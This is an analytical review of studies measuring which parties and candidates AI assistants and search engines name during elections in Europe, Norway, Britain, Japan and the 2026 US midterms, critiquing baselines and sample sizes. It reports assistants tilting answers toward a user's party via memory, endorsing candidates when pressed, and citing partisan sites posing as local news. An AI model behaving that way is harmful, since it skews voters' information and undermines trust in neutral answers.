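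None of the questions named a party or politician. Typical searches were "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024", and the assistants received longer versions, such as "What are the best European Parliament parties?" The researchers collected 4,358 pages of search results and 205 answers from the assistants. GPT-4o extracted the names, and people checked its work. The researchers then sorted the European names into five groups: radical left, mainstream left, centre and Greens, mainstream right, and radical right.

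In Google's results, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its standing in the polls, 32 points above its result at the 2019 European election and 17 points above its share of news coverage. The other search engines showed the same pattern. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, the radical right received more mentions than all the other groups combined.

ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than the polls or the 2019 results would suggest, but not more than the news did. If Google's excess was 30 points against the polls and 17 against the news, the radical right's share of news coverage must have been about 13 points higher than its share in the polls. An assistant that matched the news would therefore be about 13 points above the polls, which mostly explains ChatGPT's result.

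ChatGPT's skew disappears when measured against media coverage because the coverage was already skewed in the same direction. In every country except Poland, the press gave the radical right more attention than its electoral strength would imply. ChatGPT may have reproduced that imbalance, while Google seems to have increased it. A voter who used ChatGPT would still have heard more about radical-right parties than their support would suggest.

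The result for ChatGPT is weaker than the one for Google, however. The 128 European answers cover two assistants and five countries, which works out at about 13 answers for each combination, and the researchers then excluded refusals. With so few answers, the lack of a detectable gap between ChatGPT and the news doesn't show that the two were equal. The researchers also calculated their error bars by resampling individual mentions instead of whole questions, so the bars may be too narrow. (Their main significance test does allow for some clustering.)

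Comparing Google with ChatGPT is also risky because the researchers counted different text. For assistants they used the whole answer, but for search engines they used only the headlines and web addresses. A story with a radical-right leader in the headline counts in full, while a newspaper's guide to every party on the ballot adds nothing if its headline names none of them. Headlines tend to name whoever is causing controversy, so a voter who clicked through may have found a more even selection of parties than the 30-point gap suggests. The share of results that named anyone in the headline ranged from 7% for Bing in Europe to 59% for Google in the US.

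Both assistants mentioned Green parties more than most of the baselines would predict, and more than the search engines did. The researchers also report an excess of radical-right mentions for ChatGPT, which could not search the web, but not for Copilot, which could. This is some evidence that an assistant with web search doesn't automatically reproduce what a search page shows, though the number of answers is too small to rely on.

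In the US, the assistants rarely named a party or politician, so it is more informative to count the issues they mentioned. The researchers asked questions such as "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?" and used voter surveys to classify each issue by which party's voters cared about it more. On Google, 83% of the mentions were of issues that mattered more to Republicans. Without the economy, which was a major concern for voters in general, the figure fell to 62%. The other search engines were fairly balanced. ChatGPT's choice of issues roughly matched their importance to voters as a whole, even though strongly Republican issues came up almost twice as often as strongly Democratic ones.

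Damião and colleagues did not measure whether mentions were positive or negative, so many of them may come from critical articles. The systems they tested are also old. Their version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o without web access, and OpenAI has since replaced that model several times and added a search tool. The study is good evidence that a neutral question can produce a lopsided set of names, but it provides little evidence about which parties today's assistants favour.

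### Even attention in Norway

A 2026 study by Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared the issues, candidates and parties in chatbots' answers with those in search results and on news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When asked conventional questions, the chatbots mentioned much the same issues and candidates as the search engines and the news. But they gave all the major parties roughly similar attention, while the news concentrated on the large ones.

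Mentions of candidates matched the news even though mentions of parties didn't. This can happen when an answer lists every party in one sentence and then discusses only the two people likely to become prime minister.

Whether equal attention counts as balance depends on the baseline. In the previous section's invented election, the parties polled at 30%, 30%, 20%, 12% and 8%. An assistant that gave each party a fifth of its mentions would have no visibility skew against equal shares. Against the polls, its total variation distance would be 0.20, twice that of the lopsided assistant in that example, and the smallest party's share of mentions would be two and a half times its share in the polls.

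In Norway, the chatbots' treatment became less even when questions included personal details such as the user's occupation or ideology. Their answers then shifted significantly towards a particular set of issues and parties. A farmer who mentioned their job might hear more about farm subsidies, and so more about the agrarian Centre Party, which could be exactly what the farmer wants. But Geiß worries that users and chatbots may create a spiral in which people reveal a leaning, receive material that suits it and then lean further.

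Geiß also surveyed voters and concluded that chatbots still had little effect. Few people used them for politics, and those who did mostly asked conventional questions, which would bring up much the same issues and candidates as the news. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and came from one country, and it will soon be outdated as more people use chatbots.

### When the assistant already knows the user

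An assistant with memory may remember a user's job or politics from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents early results from a Princeton University team that tested this on real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

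ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the team sent each question twice per setting. They measured how much the answers with memory differed from those without it, then subtracted the difference between two answers in the same setting. Two language models rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which ones used memory.

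Memory made the answers more slanted, by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and on average moved them towards the user's party. Individual answers could change much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

The two models found only 2 such recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both given with memory on. The team found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited, and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasised. That would make the slant partly a difference in salience, but a slant score also includes valence and stance, so it can't be converted into mention shares. A question such as "Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?"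 also asks about all the candidates, which leaves less room to omit one than an open question would.

Turning memory off doesn't make an account anonymous. The team points out that the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location. The "memory off" answers therefore allow a comparison within one account, but they may differ from what ChatGPT would give a user it has no information about.

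### Farage, Starmer and the 88%

The British figures come from a Guardian story published shortly before the May 2026 elections and reproduced in Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026). Peec AI, an analytics firm, ran 5,000 prompts about British politics through several AI systems, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. It repeated the prompts over several weeks, collecting more than 280,000 data points. Farage came up more than Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, across several of the systems. Labour and the Liberal Democrats were more visible than the Conservatives and the Greens.

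The story's two most striking findings are that Reform UK appeared in 88% of Google's AI Overviews and that Starmer appeared in 11% of ChatGPT's responses. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is about a party and the other about a person, and they come from different products. An answer about council tax can easily name five parties without naming any of their leaders. A reader needs Labour's rate in the same overviews to interpret the first figure, and Farage's rate in ChatGPT to interpret the second. If Labour had appeared in 90% of the overviews, for example, Reform's 88% would be unremarkable.

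Google also doesn't show an AI overview for every search. *The best AI visibility tools for marketing agencies* cites one study in which overviews appeared for 51.5% of queries and another in which the figure was 13.7%. A rate based only on searches that returned an overview would overstate how often people searching on Google see the party's name in an overview.

It is a similar mistake to compare the 88% with Reform's election results, because 88% is a mention rate, not a mention share. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), the party won roughly 28% of the 5,000 or so council seats up for election in England. If every overview that named Reform also named the same four other parties, and no other overview named any party, Reform's mention share would be 20%, which is below its share of seats. The firm's Malte Landwehr said that Reform was showing up "significantly more than you would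 expect". That may well be right, but the claim depends on a baseline, and neither figure comes with one.

Some of the prompts also encouraged the systems to rank politicians. One mentioned the local elections and the London borough of Sutton, and included the question "which political leaders are strongest on immigration policy?" ChatGPT put Farage first and wrote that his stance "resonates with voters prioritising very strict controls on immigration". Counting such an answer as a mention mixes salience with something close to endorsement. Farage was also bound to come up in an answer about immigration policy, which Sutton's councillors don't decide.

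Reform's visibility rose on immigration and council tax, while Labour was more visible on the National Health Service. The same systems would therefore have produced a different overall ranking if they had been asked more questions about health and fewer about immigration. Nobody can say which mix is realistic without knowing how often British voters ask about each issue.

Peec AI sells software that marketing teams use to track their visibility in AI systems' answers. It has the right tools for this kind of count, and its 5,000 prompts are many more than most academics use. But it also benefits when people worry about their visibility, which is a reason to want to see the full table of results before relying on the headline.

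Google replied that its overviews aim to present information objectively from a wide range of web sources and that "being mentioned in an AI Overview is not an indication of bias". That is true of any single mention, but the claim is that one party receives more mentions than others across thousands of overviews. Using a wide range of sources wouldn't rule out such an imbalance. In the European study, the press as a whole gave the radical right a larger share of coverage than its share of the vote.

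### Candidates missing from answers in the US midterms

The States United audit provides the most direct evidence about omissions for the 2026 US midterms. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT usually gave an incomplete list. It did better on other offices. The table shows the share of written answers that left out at least one declared candidate.

| Office | ChatGPT | Google's AI summaries |
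|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

ChatGPT did much worse than Google on governors and somewhat better on the other two offices, so neither product gave more complete lists across all three. Results also varied widely by state. For governor, States United found incomplete lists in 100% of answers about Arizona, 77.8% about Michigan and 44.4% about Pennsylvania. For attorney general, the figures were 77.8% for Arizona and 11.1% for Michigan. Arizona's long and changing lists of candidates explain much of this, but Pennsylvania's rate shows that the problem also occurs in less crowded races.

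These percentages probably rest on few answers, since 88.9% matches eight out of nine, 28.6% matches two out of seven, and the audit had only 402 responses across all its questions. A difference between 35.7% and 42.9% could easily be chance.

An answer that names eight of nine candidates counts as incomplete, just like one that names two. The rate of incomplete answers would also be the same whether the missing candidates were random or always came from the same party. To reveal a visibility skew, an auditor would have to publish how often each candidate appeared.

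Other midterm audits were far larger but mostly measured things other than salience. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 races, collected for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The products gave some wrong and outdated information about candidates. A count of omissions would miss how such errors affect salience. An assistant that names someone who lost the spring primary gives attention to a person nobody can vote for, possibly in place of someone on the ballot.

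In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the 2,400 answers. The questions concerned voting procedures and disputed claims about elections, so the study didn't measure how often models mention candidates, but it did find that completeness varied between products and languages. On ordinary voter questions in English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Across all six models, the rate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and the Spanish answers more often left out details that a voter would need. If lists of candidates are also less complete in Spanish, Spanish speakers would hear of fewer candidates, but the study didn't test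 this.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the LLM Election Observatory, which Abazorius (2026), in *Hey AI, who should I vote for this year?*, describes as a dashboard of how popular chatbots were answering questions about the midterms. It follows a project from the previous election, the *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), in which researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day and found that the answers changed over time and with cues about the user's background. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, write that audits like the Observatory reveal a lot about what models tell voters, how accurate they are and how answers shift with a voter's preferences. These findings don't include a count of whom the models name.

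A percentage beside a candidate's name doesn't always show their share of mentions. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracks several races daily and had collected 274,931 AI responses. In *Michigan Senate Race 2026*, Voting Monitor reports that chatbots "split" between the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, at about 51%, and the Republican Mike Rogers, at about 45%. These percentages seem to reflect favourability or support at least as much as attention, because the site presents its figures as a measure of how AI products characterise candidates and adds that one Grok model "favors" Rogers by 12.5 points. The 4% or so left for everyone else may therefore not mean that chatbots rarely mention the four minor candidates on the page.

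Shared names are also a problem on the site's Alaska page, because Dan Sullivan and Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. both ran for the Senate.

*BallotSight* (2026), from Run for Something Action, a group that supports young progressive candidates, covers 164 sample ballots in 15 states and shows what ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced for prompts such as "Tell me about the candidates on this ballot". It could be a good test of partial omission, but not of which names a chatbot would bring up unprompted, because the request refers to a particular ballot. With only one run per chatbot, though, a short entry may be due to chance.

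Local candidates probably lose the most visibility. *Why we should be wary of what GenAI tells us* (Finn, Bell and colleagues) found that AI answers to questions about the midterms tended to skew towards the national level. A voter who asks about a state or local race and gets an answer about the president and Congress learns little about the candidates in that race.

### Recommendations in Denmark and the Netherlands

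In the Danish experiment with fictitious voters, some models never ranked the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. This result is about which parties the models recommended, not which ones they mentioned.

The University of Copenhagen researchers collected the data in February and March 2026 from models including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. They gave the models no background information, so the answers relied on what the models had learned in training. A voter using an app with web search at the time might have received different recommendations, especially since Danish politics makes up very little of a typical model's training text.

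First choices exaggerate small differences between parties, so the fact that the models never chose a party doesn't show that they are hostile to it. If 100 right-leaning voters each agree with Liberal Alliance on 82% of issues and with the Conservatives on 80%, a model that always picks the closest match will recommend Liberal Alliance all 100 times, although the Conservatives fit these voters almost equally well. A list of each model's top three parties would show whether the Conservatives were a regular runner-up or absent.

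The study also shows that a model's own answers to political questions don't predict which parties it recommends. When the researchers had the models answer the questionnaire themselves, all of them placed in the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. But the parties the models over-recommended ranged from the Red–Green Alliance on the left to Liberal Alliance on the economic right.

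The Dutch data protection authority found a comparable concentration before the Netherlands' national election of October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*, chatbots suggested either the far-right Freedom Party or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA in more than half of the tests. The centre-right Christian Democrats came up rarely, even for users whose answers were close to the party's positions. Digital Watch writes that chatbots seldom "mentioned" such parties, but the authority was testing voting advice, so "mentioned" presumably means "recommended".

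### Why the results differ

The audits differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| Audit | When | Products | What the researchers counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damião and colleagues | June and November 2024 | ChatGPT, Copilot and four search engines | Parties, politicians and issues | Equal shares, polls, past results, news and voter surveys |
| Geiß | 2025 campaign | AI chatbots | Issues, candidates and parties | Search engines and news sites |
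| Peec AI | Spring 2026 | ChatGPT, AI Overviews and others | Answers that mention a party or leader | None given |
| States United | January and February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google's AI search | Lists with a candidate missing | All declared candidates |
| University of Copenhagen | February and March 2026 | Models without added information | Recommended parties | Fictitious voters' views |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | October and November 2026 | Users' own ChatGPT accounts | Partisan slant | The same account with memory off |

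The choice of baseline can explain part of the contrast between Norway and the European election. If an assistant gave each of the five European party groups a fifth of its mentions, the radical right would be over-represented relative to the polls wherever it polled below 20%. It was weak in Ireland and Portugal, for example. But ChatGPT also gave the radical right more than an equal share of mentions, which the choice of baseline does not explain.

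Results can depend on whether an audit counts politicians or parties. Damião and colleagues assigned each politician to a party and then to a group of parties, so one famous leader could account for many of a group's mentions. Geiß looked at candidates and parties separately and got different results. In Britain, counting leaders would presumably overstate Reform's prominence more than the Greens', because Reform's public image depends heavily on Farage.

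**Wording.** The Princeton audit found 2 endorsements in 576 answers. In a test by the US broadcaster NPR, however, four out of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). McQue (2026) reported on that test the day before the midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The Princeton team sent a fixed set of plain questions, such as "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?" A user who keeps pressing can apparently get an endorsement that a single question usually doesn't produce. Wording probably affects mentions in the same way, since an assistant may avoid names at first and supply them when the user insists.

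Results for one company's assistant don't carry over to another's. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) followed four chatbots across six Senate races for two months. The chatbots agreed on healthcare, but their results on prices varied, with Grok leaning Republican. Products from the same company can also differ. The Princeton team criticises audits that query models through a programming interface, citing MIT's Observatory as one that neglects how people really use chatbots. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own study, which used such an interface for five of its six models and sent every question from a blank account.

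Assistants have become much more willing to discuss politics. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the Guardian that about a year earlier they would mostly have politely declined such questions. Damião and colleagues had to leave out refusals, which varied a lot between countries, so their counts cover only the questions that assistants answered in 2024. An assistant that now answers nearly everything has many more chances to name people, including on subjects such as immigration, where one party is likely to dominate the answer.

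## Why some names come up more than others

Several steps affect whether an AI assistant's answer names a politician. The name may be common or rare in the model's training data. The model then runs web searches, opens some of the results and uses a few as sources, and the company's rules limit what the answer may contain. Several studies record which sources assistants cite, but far fewer change one of these steps while holding the others fixed, so most of the evidence is correlational.

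### What the model learned in training

Language models tend to know common facts better than rare ones. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, suggest that this may further narrow the already limited range of news outlets that assistants link to. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics. GPT-4o mini linked to about 11 outlets per topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 15, compared with 20 for Google News (the gap for Gemini could be due to chance). But the study counted outlets rather than politicians, and because all three models were searching the web, the search itself may have narrowed the range.

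For politicians, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a transit district near Denver. When people asked chatbots about the race, the answers seemed confused. Jordan Haines, who works on a tool that tracks such answers, said that chatbots often answer that obscure offices don't exist. The candidate set up profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race.

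AI assistants can also name well-known politicians who are no longer running. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which Google's AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong congressional district. It then reported that the district's long-serving congressman, Steny Hoyer, faced a Republican challenger, whom it didn't name. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January, and the answer named neither of the actual candidates for his seat, Adrian Boafo and Chris Chaffee. The mention of Hoyer could be due to decades of text about him in the training data or to an outdated web page.

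### What it searches for and cites

Miyazaki and Thompson provide the most detailed record of what assistants look up. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, the last 18 days before the US midterms, they asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five for each model, race and day. The question was open enough that each model had to choose whether to give voters instructions for voting, the candidates' positions or the latest polls.

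The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly ever searched for polls and searched mostly for positions, while Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. This probably affects who gets mentioned, because a poll often lists only the candidates with measurable support, whereas a state's official list includes everyone on the ballot. Some models also cited Kalshi, a betting market for events such as election results, more often than any site that averages polls, and betting odds similarly draw attention to the favourites.

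The models also differed in the sources they kept. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and The New York Times for Grok. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

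Because the questions and dates were the same, most of these differences must come from the products. Each product combines its own model, search tool and instructions, and the study can't identify which of these is responsible. Miyazaki and Thompson also didn't count names. Two assistants that share no sources could still name the same Democrat and the same Republican in every answer, and in a Senate race with two main candidates they quite likely would. The choice of sources probably matters more for minor candidates and local races.

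In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Haines says that chatbots run traditional searches, so a candidate must first appear in those results. What the candidate's pages contain matters after that. If Haines is right, whatever makes a politician prominent in search engines will also help make them prominent in assistants' answers.

### Which pages it can open

Some websites block the programs that AI companies use to read them, either deliberately, for example to protect copyright, or by accident. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign found that Ballotpedia was blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia's chief executive blamed faulty security settings and said the site had lifted the block in October 2026.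 Until then, a candidate's Ballotpedia profile would have done little to make them visible in ChatGPT's searches.

The sites that stay open to AI tools may not represent the web as a whole. The public-affairs firm Dewey Square found that AI tools could read far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards more easily than centre-left or highly factual outlets, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). This finding doesn't show which of the available pages assistants use.

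*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) reports an experiment that tests more directly whether sources shape answers. In the last week before Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026, the researchers asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose a party for 36,300 invented voters. Each prompt included the voter's sex, region and type of area, and 24 out of every 25 also included the voter's view on one of 12 issues. The prompt listed all eleven parties, told the model to search the web and asked for one party's name on the first line.

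When the voter gave no view, four of the five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party less than 2% of the time. When the voter opposed changing the pacifist constitution, the party's recommendation rate rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning views on corporate donations and an espionage law also had large effects. But wanting a lower consumption tax changed the rate by at most 6 points in four models and lowered it by 7 in the fifth.

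The researchers varied the views independently of everything else about the voter, so the views clearly caused these shifts. It is less clear why the models chose the Communists over other left-wing parties. Whenever the Communists took a left-leaning position on an issue, at least one other party shared it, most often the Social Democratic Party.

Miyazaki and Hall think this is because the Communist Party's website is fully open and includes a newspaper, *Akahata*, while Japan's major newspapers restrict AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The party's site was among the five most-cited sites for four of the five models. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly ever gave links. In a separate test, the models sometimes labelled parties' news pages as journalism. The researchers concede that this is not simply an error for *Akahata*, because the site looks and reads like a newspaper.

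However, the two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source and shifted the most towards the Communists on the constitution. So the barriers can't have kept every model away from the newspapers, and using them didn't prevent the recommendation.

The researchers repeated the experiment in March with web search switched on and off to test the role of search directly. With search off, the effect of a left-leaning view on the rate of Communist recommendations became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. It also barely changed in three newer models. The table shows the increase in that rate in percentage points.

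| Model | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

Each of these figures comes from about 100 answers, only four of them for voters with no stated view, so the small differences aren't meaningful. But the effect is clearly large even with search off. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* therefore goes too far when it describes the results as "driven by which sources models can access". Access during a search seems to explain part of the effect in two models and little in the others. The party's open website may also have given it a large presence in the models' training text, which would fit the results with search off, but the experiment didn't test this. It would also have been useful to run the same prompts again with the newspapers' barriers lifted.

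Miyazaki and Hall also tested the effect of a single source by running Grok 4.1 Fast with and without access to posts on the social network X. Adding X raised the share of recommendations for the left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi by 1.9 points, and lowered the share for the governing Liberal Democrats by 1.4 points and for the Communists by 1.0. This is good evidence that a new source can change an answer, but the changes were small.

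In all of these results, the models recommended parties from a list in the prompt, so the results don't show which parties a model would bring up by itself. The experiment does show that the Communists' web pages reached the models far more often than those of their closest rivals. An open question such as "Which parties are against changing the constitution?" would show whether the Communists also get more mentions.

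### Company rules

A company can instruct or train its assistant to decline certain questions, to present several sides or to prefer certain sources. Outsiders seldom see these rules and have to infer them from the answers.

In the Japanese experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to recommend a party to 66% of voters who gave no view, and GPT-5 Mini refused 55%. The two versions of Grok never refused. GPT-5 Mini refused right-leaning voters slightly more often than left-leaning ones (21% against 16%), and it refused about 38% of those who wanted tighter rules on foreign workers or permanent residency. If refusals depend on the voter's views, some parties will lose more recommendations than others. Those parties may lose fewer mentions than recommendations, because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal even if it summarised several parties.

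A rule about balance could also affect whom an assistant mentions. An assistant that always presents "both sides" would presumably mention the second-largest party more often, but might not mention the third any more often.

AI companies may also favour certain types of source on political questions. According to *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the marketing firm Evertune, about 86% of ChatGPT's sources for prompts about the midterms in July 2026 were "earned" sites, mainly news outlets, compared with 41% for all of Evertune's prompts that month. Evertune concludes that AI companies have steered their models towards trusted sources on elections. That may be true, but ordinary search results could produce a similar gap, because the web contains far more news about elections than about most of the products a marketing firm asks about.

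Better evidence that a company can change its assistant's sources quickly comes from the case of a small website that ChatGPT cited often until The Washington Post asked OpenAI about it.

### Trying to be mentioned

Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, built the Ballot Brief, a website with profiles of thousands of candidates. He used AI agents to gather the information and wanted chatbots as well as people to read it. To test how well this had worked, Duncan and Schaul had six companies' chatbots write a voter guide for an address in each of the roughly 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. According to Ezrick's own data, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

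After the reporters shared their results with OpenAI, ChatGPT's rate fell to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI probably caused the drop, since it replied that it acts on issues people bring to its attention. Claude had relied on established non-profit voter guides in the first round but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second, and Anthropic didn't explain why. Citation rates can evidently change a lot within weeks for reasons outsiders can't see, which makes before-and-after comparisons less certain.

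The Ballot Brief covers candidates of all parties, so a high citation rate makes the website more visible without necessarily favouring anyone on the ballot. Its mistakes and gaps can still affect how assistants mention politicians. The site merged two men called Robert Garcia, both running in California, into a single profile, and it had little information about some members of Congress. An assistant that relied on those pages could easily confuse the two Garcias or say less about those members.

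Partisan sites that pose as local news, which journalists call "pink slime", are a clearer attempt to favour particular candidates. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cite them, and its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main findings. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of their 168 answers, and noted that a source was partisan in only one answer.

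The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). That difference is substantial, but the gap between ChatGPT and Copilot, which cited the sites in 13 of 24 answers, could be chance. The 48.2% figure also doesn't apply to election questions in general, because the analysts deliberately asked about subjects the sites had covered. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem.

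The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts thought the gap might be due more to how often the sites publish than to any political bias in the chatbots, since the left-leaning sites had posted far more. That is plausible, but a proper test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning sites that publish equally often. The audit also counted citations rather than names. Because a partisan site can attack candidates as well as promote them, citing it might raise an opponent's mention rate.

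In one documented case, a citation and a favourable mention did go together. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race, and NPR could not establish who ran them. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network also promoted, said she wasn't behind the sites and didn't know who was. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so an assistant can search the web without promoting them.

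ChatGPT would probably have named McCann even without the Beacon, because he was a major-party candidate in a close race. The Beacon more likely affected where he appeared in the answer (exposure) and how much the answer praised him (valence). Asking the same question with the site removed from the search results would test this.

Most campaigns use more ordinary methods. They publish clear answers to common questions, describe their policies in more detail and keep reference pages up to date. An industry called answer engine optimisation now helps them do this. The New York Times describes one candidate who used it, Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support, a chatbot had recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses, which was also Lloyd's main theme. After Lloyd added a question-and-answer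 page to his website, the chatbot favoured him instead.

This is a single case without a comparison, and it concerns a recommendation. The same chatbot might have given a different answer the second time even if Lloyd had changed nothing. Asking 20 times before the change and 20 times after would have been much more convincing. A study for a Democratic-aligned firm has a similar weakness. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that chatbots repeatedly cited the issue pages of Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, and that the researchers credited the pages' detail and clear labels. But his pages may have ranked higher in searches because he was the sitting senator.

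The best causal evidence comes from Caucus AI, a company that researches how chatbots present candidates. According to The New York Times, it found that newly published text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer. That is too fast for training to explain, so the chatbot must have retrieved the new text. The test shows that changing a page can change an answer. It doesn't show how many extra mentions a candidate gains from a better page, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors may well remove promotional text.

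### Attention that feeds on itself

An assistant's mentions also depend on how much attention a politician already receives, and they may add to that attention. When many people search for a candidate, editors have a reason to run more stories about that candidate. Those stories give an assistant more pages to find and, later, more training text. If the assistant then names the candidate more often, more people may search for them. Search interest, news coverage or mentions by assistants could rise first and increase the other two.

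An audit might find that the candidates with the most news coverage also get the most mentions from ChatGPT. The coverage may have caused the mentions, but a scandal or a rise in the polls could have caused both. It is similarly hard to tell whether news coverage improves a candidate's polling, because journalists write more about candidates who are gaining support. Changes over time can also be hard to interpret. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* found that after Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", as Fortune (2025) reported. The researchers cautioned that the news did not necessarily cause the shift, since other things were changing too.

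How much this matters depends on how strongly each step feeds the next. Suppose that 100 extra mentions of a candidate create enough interest and coverage to produce another 20. Those 20 would produce 4 more, and so on, for a total of 125. In general, if each mention leads to *k* more, the total is the original number multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.2 the circle adds a quarter, but at *k* = 0.8 it multiplies an initial advantage by five. The true value for AI assistants is unknown. It is presumably low while only 8% of US adults use chatbots for election information, and it may be higher for little-known candidates, for whom a handful of new articles is a large increase.

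Part of this feedback loop can run without voters or journalists. AI agents wrote most of the Ballot Brief, a site that other companies' assistants then used as a source. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment. If AI-written sites give more space to politicians whom models already mention often, assistants could keep favoring the same names.

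A researcher can test one part of this feedback loop by changing it at random. For example, they could improve the reference pages of a randomly chosen half of the candidates in a large set of local races, then count how often assistants name each candidate. Prior fame, polls and news coverage would be about the same in both halves, so a difference in mention rates would have to come from the pages.

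## How a mention could change a vote

An extra mention of a politician could change a vote even if it gives no reason to vote for them. It could alter which issues the voter uses to compare candidates, bring a candidate to mind as a possible choice, or make a name familiar. Each effect favours different politicians and is strongest in different elections.

### Changing the weight of an issue

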